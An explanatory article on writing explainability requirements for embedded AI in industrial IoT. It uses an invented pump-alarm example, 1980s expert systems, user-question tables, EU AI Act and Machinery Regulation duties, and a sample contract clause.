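# Explainability as a requirement for embedded AI in the industrial internet of things

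## What embedded AI does in a plant, and what it means to explain its decisions

The industrial internet of things (IIoT) is the network of sensors, controllers and machines whose data a factory, power station or process plant uses to monitor and control physical work. Embedded AI is a trained model that runs inside one of those devices, or on a nearby computer, within tight limits on memory, time and power. Plants use such models to raise alarms, reject faulty parts, plan maintenance and sometimes change machine settings. Explainability is the degree to which a system lets a given user understand why it made a decision, well enough for that user's task. When explainability is a requirement, a buyer can ask for it and a supplier has to demonstrate it, as with accuracy or response time.

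The Industry IoT Consortium's *A Framework for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists smart manufacturing, robotics and predictive maintenance (repair timed by signs of wear) among the uses of industrial AI. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes. The risks listed in the guidance include process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. An operator who sees only an alarm, with no explanation, has little chance of noticing drift.

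### From sensor to operator

A sensor bolted to a machine turns vibration into an electrical signal. A small device beside it samples the signal and reduces it to a few numbers, such as the average strength of the vibration over the last second. A gateway, which is a computer on site, collects the numbers from many such devices and passes them to the control system, which holds the machine settings and sends commands to motors and valves. The control system receives these numbers along with everything else it monitors, and an operator sees a value, a trend line or an alarm on a screen. Detail is lost along the way, and if the device kept only the average, nobody in the control room can look at the original vibration waveform.

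Engineers often use the Purdue model to describe a plant's devices and networks as a hierarchy of layers. The news site ClearanceJobs reports that the 2025 guidance follows that scheme. A trained AI model can run at almost any layer. On the sensor device, it can respond quickly and keep working when the network is down, but it has to be small. A gateway can run a larger model and combine signals from several machines. A server elsewhere in the plant, or in another city, can run a still larger one.

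In the 1980s Westinghouse, the American maker of turbines and generators, ran its diagnostic program in Orlando, Florida, rather than in the power plants it served. *Online, Artificial Intelligence-Based Turbine Generator Diagnostics* (Osborne, 1986) describes how a data centre in the plant sent measurements to Orlando, where the program made a diagnosis and returned it, with recommended actions, to the operator's display. Bellows (2019), one of the developers, explains in *Early AI Diagnostics at Westinghouse* that power plant control systems of the time could not run rule-based programs, and that a central site let specialists revise the rules quickly and apply lessons from one plant to others. The data travelled over leased telephone lines, so to save capacity the plant sent a new value only when it fell outside a band around the last one sent. As a result, a sensor frozen at one value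 would look the same from Orlando as a sensor on a steady process, because neither produces new data.

Where an explanation is computed therefore limits what it can cover, because it can use only the data that reaches that place. Small devices also limit explanation. *Explainable AI over the Internet of Things (IoT)* (Jagatheesaperumal, Pham and colleagues, 2022) found very limited support for explanation in this field and attributed this to the devices' scarce resources.

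Wherever it runs, a model may advise, as when it raises an alarm, or act, as when it rejects a part or slows a motor. A model that acts has usually done so before anyone reads its reasons. *Process control system with reconfigurable expert rules and control modules*, a US patent on expert-system control, lists what the controller should tell the operator: that it acted or decided not to, how large the action was, where it took place, why, and what effect it might have. The patent also calls for a record of every action, because the effects can last longer than a shift and the person who deals with them may not have been on duty when the controller made the change.

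When an AI system gives advice, the explanation has to come before the decision. Gugaliya and Harper argue in *Explainable artificial intelligence* that plant operators and managers must understand the rationale for a recommendation before they will carry out costly actions. Their article appeared in the house magazine of ABB, an automation company that sells such systems, so this is partly a sales argument, but the sums involved lend it some weight. Bellows puts the impact of an unplanned outage at a power plant in the millions of dollars. A few days' warning can move the outage to a weekend, when replacement power is typically cheaper, but only if someone agrees to shut down a unit that appears to be running well.

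### An alarm on a pump

The following example and its numbers are invented. A cooling-water pump in a process plant has three sensors, which measure vibration, bearing temperature and motor current. A microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) on the pump runs a classifier, a model that sorts its input into classes, here "normal" and "alarm". The classifier computes an alarm probability from the latest readings. This probability is 0.05 in normal running.

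One afternoon the classifier's output is 0.90. The microcontroller sends an alarm to the gateway, which passes it to the control system, and the alarm appears on the control-room screen. The pump keeps running because the classifier's output is only advisory. The operator has to decide whether to leave the pump alone, send a technician or stop it. Stopping a healthy pump would disrupt the process unnecessarily, but a failing pump may be wrecked if it is left running.

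The 0.90 is an output of the model. To find out whether nine out of ten alarms at that level are real faults, the plant would have to count them. The operator can see that 0.90 is far from 0.05, but can't tell from the number which reading changed it or whether that reading is reliable.

### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Writers on the subject use these three words loosely and often interchangeably. *Explainability and Interpretability Concepts for Edge AI Systems*, by Vermesan, Piuri and colleagues, offers a usable distinction for "edge" models, which run close to the source of their data. It defines explainability as the ability to explain a decision in terms that the end user understands, and interpretability as the ability to understand the decision-making process itself, because the model gives clear information about how its inputs relate to its outputs.

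Suppose the pump's classifier were a short decision tree that raised the alarm when vibration was above one limit and bearing temperature was above another. A person could follow that rule directly, so the tree would be an interpretable model. If the classifier is a neural network, the operator learns nothing from reading its weights, and an engineer needs a post-hoc explanation, which is computed by a separate method. An attribution, for instance, divides the rise from 0.05 to 0.90 among the three sensors.

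Vermesan and colleagues associate interpretability mostly with training, evaluation and quality assurance, and explainability with the model in use. That seems a fair description of who usually asks for each, but the division is not strict. An engineer investigating a false alarm on a working pump also needs to understand the model's process.

Transparency concerns what a person can inspect. Vermesan and colleagues call a model transparent when its design lays its working open, as in linear regression, decision trees and rule-based methods. A transparent system can still explain nothing to the person using it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives an example from MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections. The paper, written by MYCIN's developers, describes an early command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule the program was working on. This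 was enough for the programmer, who had added the command to find bugs, but physicians could use it only after the team wrote a translator that turned the rules into English. Because the same rule can be clear to one user and not to another, the definition of explainability at the start mentions a given user and that user's task.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the probability was 0.90 this afternoon. An operator responding to an alarm needs this kind. A global explanation covers the whole model, showing which sensors matter most across all the conditions it meets and whether each raises or lowers the probability. The engineer who must approve the classifier for forty pumps needs this kind, as does anyone checking whether the model relies on irrelevant signals. Neither kind can replace the other. Vibration might have the most influence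 on the pump model over a year while bearing temperature alone caused this particular alarm, and an operator who had only the yearly ranking would send the technician to check the wrong thing.

### Two questions in one "why"

When the operator asks why the alarm sounded, she may want to know what the model responded to, what is wrong with the pump, or both. In principle, the classifier and its inputs are enough to answer the first question, but answering the second may require information the classifier doesn't have.

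When MYCIN's developers went through the program's poor answers, they found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information was available about the patient and what had come up earlier in the session. They also found that the rules lacked what they called support knowledge, the underlying mechanism that makes a rule's conclusion follow from its conditions, so MYCIN could show which rule it had used but not why the rule was a good one.

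For the pump the gap is easy to see. Suppose an explanation method reports that high vibration pushed the probability up, and suppose that the report is correct. At least three situations fit it:

- A bearing has worn and the pump is shaking. The machine has failed, or is about to, and the alarm is right. The pump needs a new bearing.
- The bracket that holds the vibration sensor has come loose, so the sensor rattles while the pump runs smoothly. This is a sensor failure, and a technician can fix it with a spanner. Network failures belong in the same group, because they too come between the machine and the screen: a stalled gateway can leave 0.90 on display long after the pump has settled.
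- The plant now runs the pump faster than it did when engineers gathered the training data. The vibration really is higher, it is harmless at that speed, and the training data held no example of it. The machine and the sensor are both sound and the model has failed. It needs new data, or a rule that switches it off at speeds it was not trained for.

Bellows reports that the chemical sensors in Westinghouse's power plants were generally less reliable than the equipment they monitored, because they worked near the limit of what they could detect. Some failed while still showing a plausible reading. A sodium sensor might stop responding while it displayed one part per billion, which is within the normal range, so the failure would raise no alarm. On the pump, a vibration sensor stuck at its usual value could hold the probability near 0.05 while the bearing wears out, and the useful question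 would then be why the alarm did not sound.

Models can fail because of drift. They can also fail because their training data do not span the full range of conditions, a cause Gugaliya and Harper identify and the one that affects the pump at its new speed. Vermesan and colleagues mention models that base their decisions on entirely incorrect features of the data. Such a model can score well for months, and an explanation of what it responded to may be the first sign of a problem, provided that the reader knows enough about pumps to find the explanation odd.

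So an accurate explanation of the model's decision narrows down what might be wrong with the pump, but it doesn't identify the fault. That takes other evidence, such as a second sensor, the maintenance log, or a technician checking the casing by touch.

### What the expert systems of the 1980s could explain

Plant engineers wanted reasons from diagnostic software long before they had neural networks on microcontrollers. The programs of the 1980s were expert systems, which reach conclusions by chaining if-then rules that specialists help to write. Their explanation functions came largely from MYCIN. Randy Davis, who joined that project in the mid-1970s, turned its early rule display into a command called WHY. When the program asked for a fact, the user could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted the question. Typing it again showed the goal that the rule served, and so on up to the main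 goal of the consultation. Another command, HOW, followed the other branches of the reasoning downward. *Knowledge Representation Issues*, from a textbook on AI, describes the same two questions and a third, "whynot", which asks why the system failed to reach a conclusion and is the one to ask when a sensor is stuck.

Westinghouse built its diagnostic program, PDS, on MYCIN's principles. Bellows explains that the company passed over neural networks, which already existed, mainly because it had too little data. Breakdowns were so infrequent that there were few examples to learn from, and most plant data were ink lines on paper charts. A second drawback was that no one could explain why a neural network reached a conclusion. Gugaliya and Harper present the choice as a matter of trust. Bellows's account is probably safer to rely on, because he helped build the system and the lack of examples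 would have ruled out neural networks by itself. But Harper was also on the Westinghouse team, and explanation clearly mattered to both men. Bellows lists the ability to explain why a diagnosis occurred among the important goals of the design.

PDS was a network in which rules carried a degree of confidence from sensor readings to intermediate hypotheses, and from those to named malfunctions. In the chemistry system, a high value from the sodium sensor on the condensate (the water that forms when steam cools) supported the hypothesis that sodium was high. A rule then passed the confidence on to a separate, *validated* version of that hypothesis. Other rules compared the sensor with its neighbours, and if the comparison showed that the sensor was degraded, they reduced the confidence that could pass. The diagnosis of the plant's equipment used only the validated version. An engineer could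 trace a diagnosis back step by step, and the trace kept "the sensor reads high" separate from "the sodium is high" and from "this equipment has a fault". Osborne reports correct diagnoses of instrument problems as well as generator problems.

That design separates machine failures from sensor failures. To catch errors in the rules themselves, Westinghouse had a method that runs a rule base exhaustively on known abnormal inputs and checks that it reaches the expected conclusions. Gugaliya and Harper cite the patent on this method, which names Harper as an inventor.

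PDS could give a trace of its reasoning only because people had written the steps. Bellows gave his hypotheses long descriptive names and solved each problem in small steps, and he credits those habits with keeping a rule base understandable even after years without maintenance. The chemistry system had more than 4,000 rules by 1988. With terse names, engineers could still have inspected those rules but would have found them nearly unreadable. A trained classifier has no named intermediate steps unless someone designs them in, so an engineer who wants a similar trace has to choose a model that provides one or compute a substitute afterwards.

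Some of these systems reported to the people on shift. Gray and King (1991), in *User interface graphically improves generator AI diagnostics*, describe a screen at a nuclear plant in the American Midwest that showed control-room operators the key variables behind each generator diagnosis, recommended actions, and trend lines for sensors they chose. They state that seeing the key variables increased the operators' understanding and confidence, but their summary cites no test of this, and greater confidence helps only when the diagnosis is right. Milne (1992), in *Amethyst*, describes an expert system for pumps, fans and motors that analysed vibration patterns as an experienced specialist would and reported whether the machine was working properly and, if not, what the problem was. This answered the operator's question about the machine more directly than a bare probability of 0.90 would.

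The evidence that users wanted explanations is firmer for medicine than for industry. MYCIN's developers surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable advice program. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for how they use the advice, so the developers thought they had to understand the basis for a conclusion. A plant operator who stops a pump is in a similar position, but it seems that nobody at Westinghouse ran an equivalent survey of operators.

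Bellows instead compares two products. The generator system was meant for operators, who might know that something was wrong but usually could not diagnose it. The chemistry system was meant for chemists, who generally could diagnose the problem themselves. Only the generator system survived the budget cuts of the 1990s. Two products are a small sample, and money was short for reasons unrelated to explanation, but Bellows still put the choice of audience first among his lessons.

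## Writing explainability into the specification: users' questions and legal duties

A specification sets out what a buyer wants a system to do and how the supplier will prove that it does. The requirement "the system shall be explainable" is of little use because it doesn't specify a user, a question or a test. A supplier could claim to meet it by handing over a printout of the network's weights. Westinghouse's experience with operators and chemists suggests first identifying who will read the explanations and what each reader has to decide.

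### From users to questions

Five kinds of user matter for the cooling-water pump. The control-room operator has a few minutes to decide how to respond to an alarm. The field technician needs to know where to look first on the pump. The maintenance engineer plans repairs for forty such pumps. The model developer, who usually works for the supplier, has to find out why an alarm was wrong. An auditor from an insurer or a public authority may ask a year later whether the plant acted properly given the information it had.

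Companies further up the supply chain may belong on the list too. In *Holistic Explainability Requirements for End-to-End Machine Learning in IoT Cloud Systems*, Nguyen, Phung and colleagues describe a firm that predicts equipment failures in a mobile network's radio stations. The network's owner wants explanations from the firm, which depends on its own developers. Other companies make the equipment and supply the electricity and backup power. They call a dependency direct when one party produces an explanation for another, and indirect when the explanation passes through a chain. If the developers never recorded which data they trained the model on, the firm can't tell the owner. The pump sensor's manufacturer will never read an explanation, but only the manufacturer knows how the sensor behaves when it starts to fail, and the plant needs that information to judge a reading.

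The next step is to watch these people work. This is more reliable than asking them what they want explained, because few have used an industrial AI system for long enough to know. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* is a guidebook from the EXPLAIN research project, which ran from 2022 to 2025 with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. The project's interviewers began by asking operators about the process and its risks, their goals and the support systems they already had. They asked whether those systems were always correct and which parts were hard to understand. Near the end, they asked what operators thought of suggestions that came with explanations.

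The project then used task analysis, which ties each piece of information a user needs to a stage of the industrial process. In a pulp mill's digester (the vessel that cooks wood chips into pulp), an operator's change can take several hours to show any effect, so an explanation has to cover the hours before or ahead. For a pump that may be about to seize, the last few minutes matter more. The project also used work domain analysis, which starts from the functions a plant has to maintain and its safe limits, and derives the tasks from those. This can reveal needs that operators don't think to mention, such as knowing whether the standby pump is available before stopping the one in use.

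The project wrote the resulting needs as questions that users might ask about the model, a method it took from Liao, Gruen and Miller's *Questioning the AI* (2020). Liao and her colleagues compiled a list of such questions and refined it in interviews with 20 designers who worked on AI products. The questions cover what data the model learned from, how accurate it is, how it works overall, why it gave this output, why it did not give another, and what it would do if an input changed. Writing needs as questions helps in a specification because a tester can check whether the answers are right. A tester can alter one reading on purpose and see whether the system correctly answers "Which reading raised this alarm?", but has no such check for "The operator needs insight into the vibration data."

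For each question, the specification then needs to state what the answer must contain, how soon it must arrive, and what result counts as a pass. The list for the invented pump might look like this.

| User | Question | Content of the answer | Deadline | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which reading raised this alarm, and is that sensor working? | One sensor, its value, its normal range and the result of a sensor check | 5 seconds | Right sensor in tests with deliberately altered readings |
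| Field technician | What should I check first? | The sensor's position, the last hour of readings and the faults that fit them | 5 minutes | Technicians go to the right part first in 8 of 10 staged faults |
| Maintenance engineer | What does the model respond to across all forty pumps? | The sensors' influence over a year, at each running speed | 1 working day | A second engineer gets the same ranking from the stored data |
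| Model developer | Why did the model miss this fault? | The inputs, processing steps and model version | 1 working day | Rerunning the stored inputs gives the same probability |
| Auditor | What did the plant know when it acted? | The alarm, the explanation on the screen and the action, with times | 5 working days | No gaps in 50 alarms picked at random |

Each deadline depends on the decision the explanation supports. The operator needs the explanation within five seconds because they have other alarms to deal with and will act on this one with or without a reason. The engineer's ranking can take a day because nobody uses it to decide whether to stop a pump.

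Nguyen and colleagues suggest also recording beside each entry who asked for it, who has to satisfy it, which phase of development it concerns, its priority and the reason for it. Recording the reason is worth the effort because plants change, and an engineer who finds an expensive requirement ten years later can drop it safely only if she knows what it was for. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend going back to the users as development proceeds. They illustrate the template with one example but do not test whether it identifies needs that ordinary interviews miss.

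### What users asked for when researchers asked them

Duque Anton, Schneider and Schotten (2022), in *On Explainability in AI-Solutions*, surveyed work from many fields and found that the right explanation depends heavily on who receives it. One study they cover found that most explanation methods serve machine learning engineers who want to adjust their own models. Accuracy figures may satisfy such an engineer, but a user is more likely to want the information that led to one particular result.

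Studies of industrial users are few and small. Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, questioned 11 production planners, the whole planning team for the German sites of a multinational manufacturer. The software was an optimiser, which searches for a good production schedule, rather than a model that reads sensors. The planners' position is still fairly close to the pump operator's, because both answer for the result of a program's recommendation.

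The 31 questions covered two tasks. In the first, a delivery fails to arrive and the planner has to repair the schedule quickly. The second is the daily planning of future jobs. Six of the 11 planners would not trust the program's new schedule without further information in the repair task, and eight would not in daily planning. The planners wanted a description of the schedule, its scores on the measures they cared about, and the reasons for those scores, but none asked for a fully transparent model for the repair task. Nine wanted no more information about the search process than would fit in a tooltip (the small box that appears when a user points at an item on the screen), and two wanted half a page.

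Eight of the same 11 also asked for a detailed description of the underlying algorithms, which seems inconsistent with the tooltip. One planner suggested logging the full description for documentation and later fault-finding, but leaving it off the screen. This would make them separate requirements for different occasions, which supports the separate rows for operator and auditor in the table above.

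Before the survey, data scientists on the project filled in the questionnaire as they expected the planners to. They predicted the answers well, although they disagreed with some of them and would have preferred statistical assurances themselves. A developer can therefore probably draft the operator's questions, as long as she doesn't substitute her own.

Heider and colleagues acknowledge that eleven people from one company can't support general claims, that researchers from the company and the university were present, and that the planners were describing what they would want from a system they had not yet used. The EXPLAIN Project did show operators prototypes, and it found that operators think in terms of causes, while common measures of a sensor's importance often rest on correlation. An operator who reads "vibration: 80%" may think vibration is causing the trouble, when the figure describes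 only its influence on the model's output. The specification should therefore state whether an explanation must identify the cause of the trouble or what influenced the model's output.

### Answers that last as long as the machine

A pump can run for decades, during which its classifier may change every year. If an investigator asks in 2032 about an alarm from 2027, the supplier may have retrained the model five times since then. An explanation computed with the current version would describe a different model from the one that raised the alarm.

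Mueller, Recker and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Explainability of Complex AI Systems*, take up this problem for the car industry, where engineers use chains of AI tools to process thousands of linked technical requirements. A vehicle stays on the road long after the tools that helped to design it have gone. Mueller and colleagues therefore want explanations to remain available over the whole life of the AI system and of the products built with it, and across every tool in the chain. They sort explanation needs along four dimensions:

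- the consumer, who may be another program, an engineer, a tester or a lawyer
- the part of the system that needs explaining, from its fixed structure to the interactions between its parts
- the depth, from a traffic light through a short justification to a proof in formal logic
- the speed, from days through hours or minutes to seconds

They derive 20 requirements from these. Nine concern what each AI component must report about its own use: its identity, its inputs and outputs, the configuration and sequence of steps it was part of, the time, the place, who or what started it, why, and how well it performed. For the pump, that means storing the version number and the readings at the moment of the alarm, because neither can be recovered later. The requirements also apply to the small program beside the sensor that turns the waveform into an average, since a change there alters the classifier's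 input even if the classifier stays the same.

The paper is a preprint, and its authors have not yet built or evaluated the recording system they describe. Twenty requirements would be a lot for a microcontroller to meet. The general duty is much easier to meet. Whoever replaces the model must keep the old one and the records needed to run it again.

### When EU law treats a plant's model as high-risk

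The closest thing in EU law to a duty of explanation is in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Articles 12, 13 and 14 cover logging, transparency and human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As of December 2026, these articles do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

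An industrial system can be high-risk because of its use or because of its role in a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that a system is not high-risk merely because it operates in one of the listed sectors. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an independent body to assess the product. The duties for these systems start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further delay, because both dates are fixed whether or not the standards are finished.

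Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which the Omnibus redefined. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. According to the recitals (the explanatory part of the law), systems that serve only performance optimisation, efficiency, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety have no safety function.

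The pump's classifier advises on maintenance in a process plant that does not supply water or power to the public, so it is probably not high-risk. The word "property" leaves some room for argument, since the alarm exists partly to protect an expensive pump from damage. If the same classifier were in a power station and its output shut down a pump to prevent dangerous overheating, it would look much more like a safety component in the supply of electricity, with duties from December 2027. Because identical software could be classified differently in the two plants, a buyer should write the intended purpose into the specification and review it whenever someone proposes to connect an advisory alarm to a switch.

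One transitional rule will matter a great deal in industry because equipment stays in service for so long. If a supplier lawfully sells the first unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, later units of that type are also exempt from the new duties as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change makes the duties apply. The recitals do not settle whether retraining a model on new data counts as such a change. The question is a practical one for the pump, because retraining is the obvious remedy when the plant starts to run it at a new speed.

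### What Articles 12, 13 and 14 require

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs let an investigator reconstruct an alarm, but Article 12 does not require the system to show the operator the reason for it.

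Article 13 comes closer to requiring explainability. The system's operation must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Because of that qualifier, a supplier whose system has no such ability has nothing to describe, but it would still have to show that deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

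Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For the pump operator, this would mean at least knowing that 0.90 is not a measured failure rate.

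These articles set an aim but leave the method, content, deadline and pass mark to the supplier, so The EXPLAIN Project overstates them when it describes them as specific requirements for explainability. Article 86 of the Act gives people significantly affected by a high-risk system's individual decision a right to an explanation, but it expressly excludes critical infrastructure, the part of Annex III most relevant to a plant. Even a buyer whose system is plainly high-risk therefore has to write the details into the contract.

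### Machinery follows a separate path

Disagreement over industrial AI nearly blocked the Omnibus. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to exclude products such as machinery, toys and medical devices from the Act, arguing that existing safety law already regulated them heavily. In the final text, the European Parliament and Council treated machinery separately by moving the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the Act, including Articles 12, 13 and 14, does not apply directly to products in Section B.

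In their place, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by the legislators. These must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logs, transparency and oversight, and apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, notes that the level of protection will depend on what those acts contain. Until they are adopted, machine builders know what their future duties will cover and when they will apply, but not how they will be worded.

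The move does not cover pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in process plants. The laws for this equipment are in Section A, so Articles 12 to 14 will still apply directly to a high-risk safety component in a pressure vessel from August 2028. Those duties may also be reduced, because by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that particular requirements of the Act can be limited.

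The Machinery Regulation imposes its own recording duties much sooner, from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Its Annex III covers control systems with fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour that work with some autonomy. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and those data must be kept for one year after collection. A separate rule requires a log of interventions in the safety software and of the versions uploaded after sale, kept for five years from each upload. Both sets of data are kept to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms.

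This is a duty to keep evidence for inspectors, and an operator might never see it. Its scope is also open to argument. A network that keeps learning in the field evolves under any reading of the term, but a supplier might claim that a classifier frozen before delivery does not, even though machine learning produced it. A plant that wants the records should ask for them in the contract to avoid this dispute.

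### Standards that bind only if the contract says so

The buyer can borrow from three further documents, none of which has the force of law.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, covers the explainability of machine learning models. It sets out what different stakeholders want from explanations, describes the available approaches and indicates which suit each objective at each stage of a system's life. It is a technical specification, which the standards bodies issue when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard. A buyer can use it as a shared vocabulary and a checklist, but it does not set a minimum level of explainability for specific equipment such as a pump.

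ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work correctly to keep people from harm. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a machine under AI control, and AI used to design safety functions. In the second case, an ordinary temperature switch might stop the pump at a dangerous temperature whatever the classifier computes. Nobody's safety would then depend on the operator reading an explanation correctly, so the specification for explanations can concentrate on good maintenance decisions. The document is a technical report and contains no requirements.

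The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The first principle is that a system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs, and the second is that its intended users can understand these explanations. The third, explanation accuracy, requires an explanation to correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The fourth, knowledge limits, requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

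For the pump, the third and fourth principles add the most. An explanation that always gave vibration as the cause would satisfy the first two on most days, because it would be present and clear. The fourth applies when the pump runs at its new speed, where the answer to "why did the alarm sound?" should begin with the fact that the model has no training data for this condition.

A buyer and supplier can make any of this binding between them by contract. But complying with these three documents does not give a supplier a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Only standards written for the purpose, which the Commission then references in the EU's Official Journal, can provide it.

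### Does good performance make explanation unnecessary?

Explainability costs money, and there is a respectable argument, developed most fully by philosophers and doctors writing about medicine, that the money is wasted. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, because they had evidence that it did. He argues that carefully testing a model's accuracy matters more than explaining how the model works. Duque Anton and colleagues note a similar view in the medical literature they surveyed.

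The argument also applies to a factory. If the classifier has caught every failing pump for three years with few false alarms, an explanation seems to give operators more to read without helping them. It may even do harm if a plausible but wrong reason persuades an operator to ignore a correct alarm.

Explaining every decision is pointless in some applications. For example, when a camera model rejects thousands of faulty bottle caps an hour, nobody reviews individual rejections, a wrong one costs almost nothing, and inspectors can measure the error rate precisely by checking a sample every shift. The person at the line needs no explanation, but the engineer who maintains the model may still want a global one now and then.

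There is less evidence for the pump classifier than a drug trial can collect from thousands of patients. Serious failures are rare, as Westinghouse found when it looked for examples to learn from, and a plant can't break thousands of pumps to get more data. Suppose the plant has had ten bearing failures and the classifier caught all ten. A classifier that catches only 74% of failures would still catch all ten about one time in twenty, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. So at the usual 95% confidence level, engineers can conclude only that the classifier catches at least 74% of failures.

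The model's track record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. Three good years at the old speed are weak evidence of how the model will perform at a new one, and the operator may not know that speed affects the model. An explanation can reveal this soon after the errors begin, while performance figures will show it only after enough mistakes have accumulated.

Even if the plant knew that nine in ten alarms were real, the operator would still have to work out whether this one is false and what the technician should bring. If the alarm names a sensor, she can check the alarm, for instance by comparing the vibration reading with the bearing temperature. The doctor in London's comparison knows what aspirin is for, but the operator can't tell from the alarm alone whether the pump needs a new bearing or a tightened bracket.

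A more practical reply rests on thinner evidence. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, Tan and Hoffmann (2026) assert that plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch a system off the first time it gives them a false output they can't explain. If they are right, a system's average performance hardly matters, because one unexplained error is enough to end its use. But they offer no data for the claim, and both work for ABB.

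Heider and colleagues asked their planners nearly the same question, whether they would trust the program to do well if it had done well in the past. For the urgent repair task, none of the 11 simply said yes. One said no, three wanted each solution described, and the other seven also wanted an account of how the program had found it. For routine planning, all 11 would rely on a good record if the solutions were described. Yet eight of the 11 used tools such as ChatGPT at home without help, probably without anyone having explained to them how those tools work. People seem to want reasons mainly when they will have to answer for the result, and they may ask for more explanation in a questionnaire than they would use.

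Whether an AI system must explain its outputs should depend on the decision they support. Measured performance can't replace an explanation when a person has to judge a single output with few past cases to go on and a mistake either way would matter. It is enough when nobody judges individual outputs and errors are minor and easy to count. An explanation can't make up for a poor model in either case, so the specification needs separate pass marks for explanation and performance. The EXPLAIN Project also recommends evaluating the two separately.

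### A clause for the pump

A buyer can use the operator's question, the legal background and the NIST principles to replace "the system shall be explainable" with a requirement that a tester can check. The pump and the numbers below are invented, and each plant would have to choose its own numbers.

1. Within five seconds of showing an alarm, the control-room screen shall name the one sensor that contributed most to the rise in alarm probability, with its current reading and its normal range.
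2. Before acceptance, the supplier shall inject 63 faults, 21 on each of the three sensors, each large enough to raise the alarm. The screen shall name the altered sensor, on time, in at least 61 of the 63 tests.
3. If a reading is missing or more than ten seconds old, or if the pump is running at a speed outside the training data, the screen shall still show the alarm. In place of a sensor's name it shall state which evidence is missing or which limit the pump has passed.
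4. The gateway shall store the readings, the model version, the probability and the text on the screen for every alarm, for as long as the pump is in service.
5. The supplier shall repeat the tests after every change to the model or to the processing of its inputs.

The first item lets the screen name only one sensor because the pump has only three. Naming two at random would include the right one two times in three, and naming all three would always include it. But a worn bearing can raise both vibration and temperature, and the operator would at first see only the sensor with the larger contribution, so the plant may want the other two available on request.

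The five-second limit starts when the alarm appears in the control room, not when the microcontroller finishes its calculation. A supplier who measures at the device can meet almost any limit and leave the customer to deal with the network delay.

The specification sets 63 tests because a much smaller number would let poor methods pass too often. A buyer who wants the right sensor at least 90% of the time might ask for nine correct answers out of ten, but a method that is right only 70% of the time would pass that test about 15% of the time. With 63 tests and at most two misses, even a method that is right 90% of the time passes only about 4% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is higher. The supplier, however, risks having a good method rejected. A method that is right 95% of the time, which the buyer would accept, has only about a 38% chance of passing, compared with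 about 97% for a method that is right 99% of the time. A supplier who finds this risk too high can offer to run more tests, which would separate good methods from mediocre ones more reliably.

Splitting the faults equally among the sensors stops a method from passing on vibration faults alone. If no realistic motor-current fault can raise the alarm, the supplier can't carry out a third of the tests, and the plant learns that the model largely ignores motor current.

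The third item will probably be the hardest to negotiate, because it requires the supplier to show a weakness of its product. It also means the supplier cannot fill a gap with the last good reading, which would make a dead sensor look healthy in the explanation. Nor can the supplier hold back an alarm until its explanation is complete, which would leave the operator worse off than if she had never asked for reasons.

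## Choosing how a decision is explained

The pump clause requires the supplier to name the sensor that contributed most to an alarm, but doesn't specify how to calculate that contribution. The available methods measure different things, so they can identify different sensors for the same alarm. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) cites a review which found that industrial fault diagnosis relies mostly on attribution, particularly a method called SHAP. The paper adds that attribution scores suit model developers and data scientists. An operator or technician may need a different kind of explanation.

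### Models that people can read

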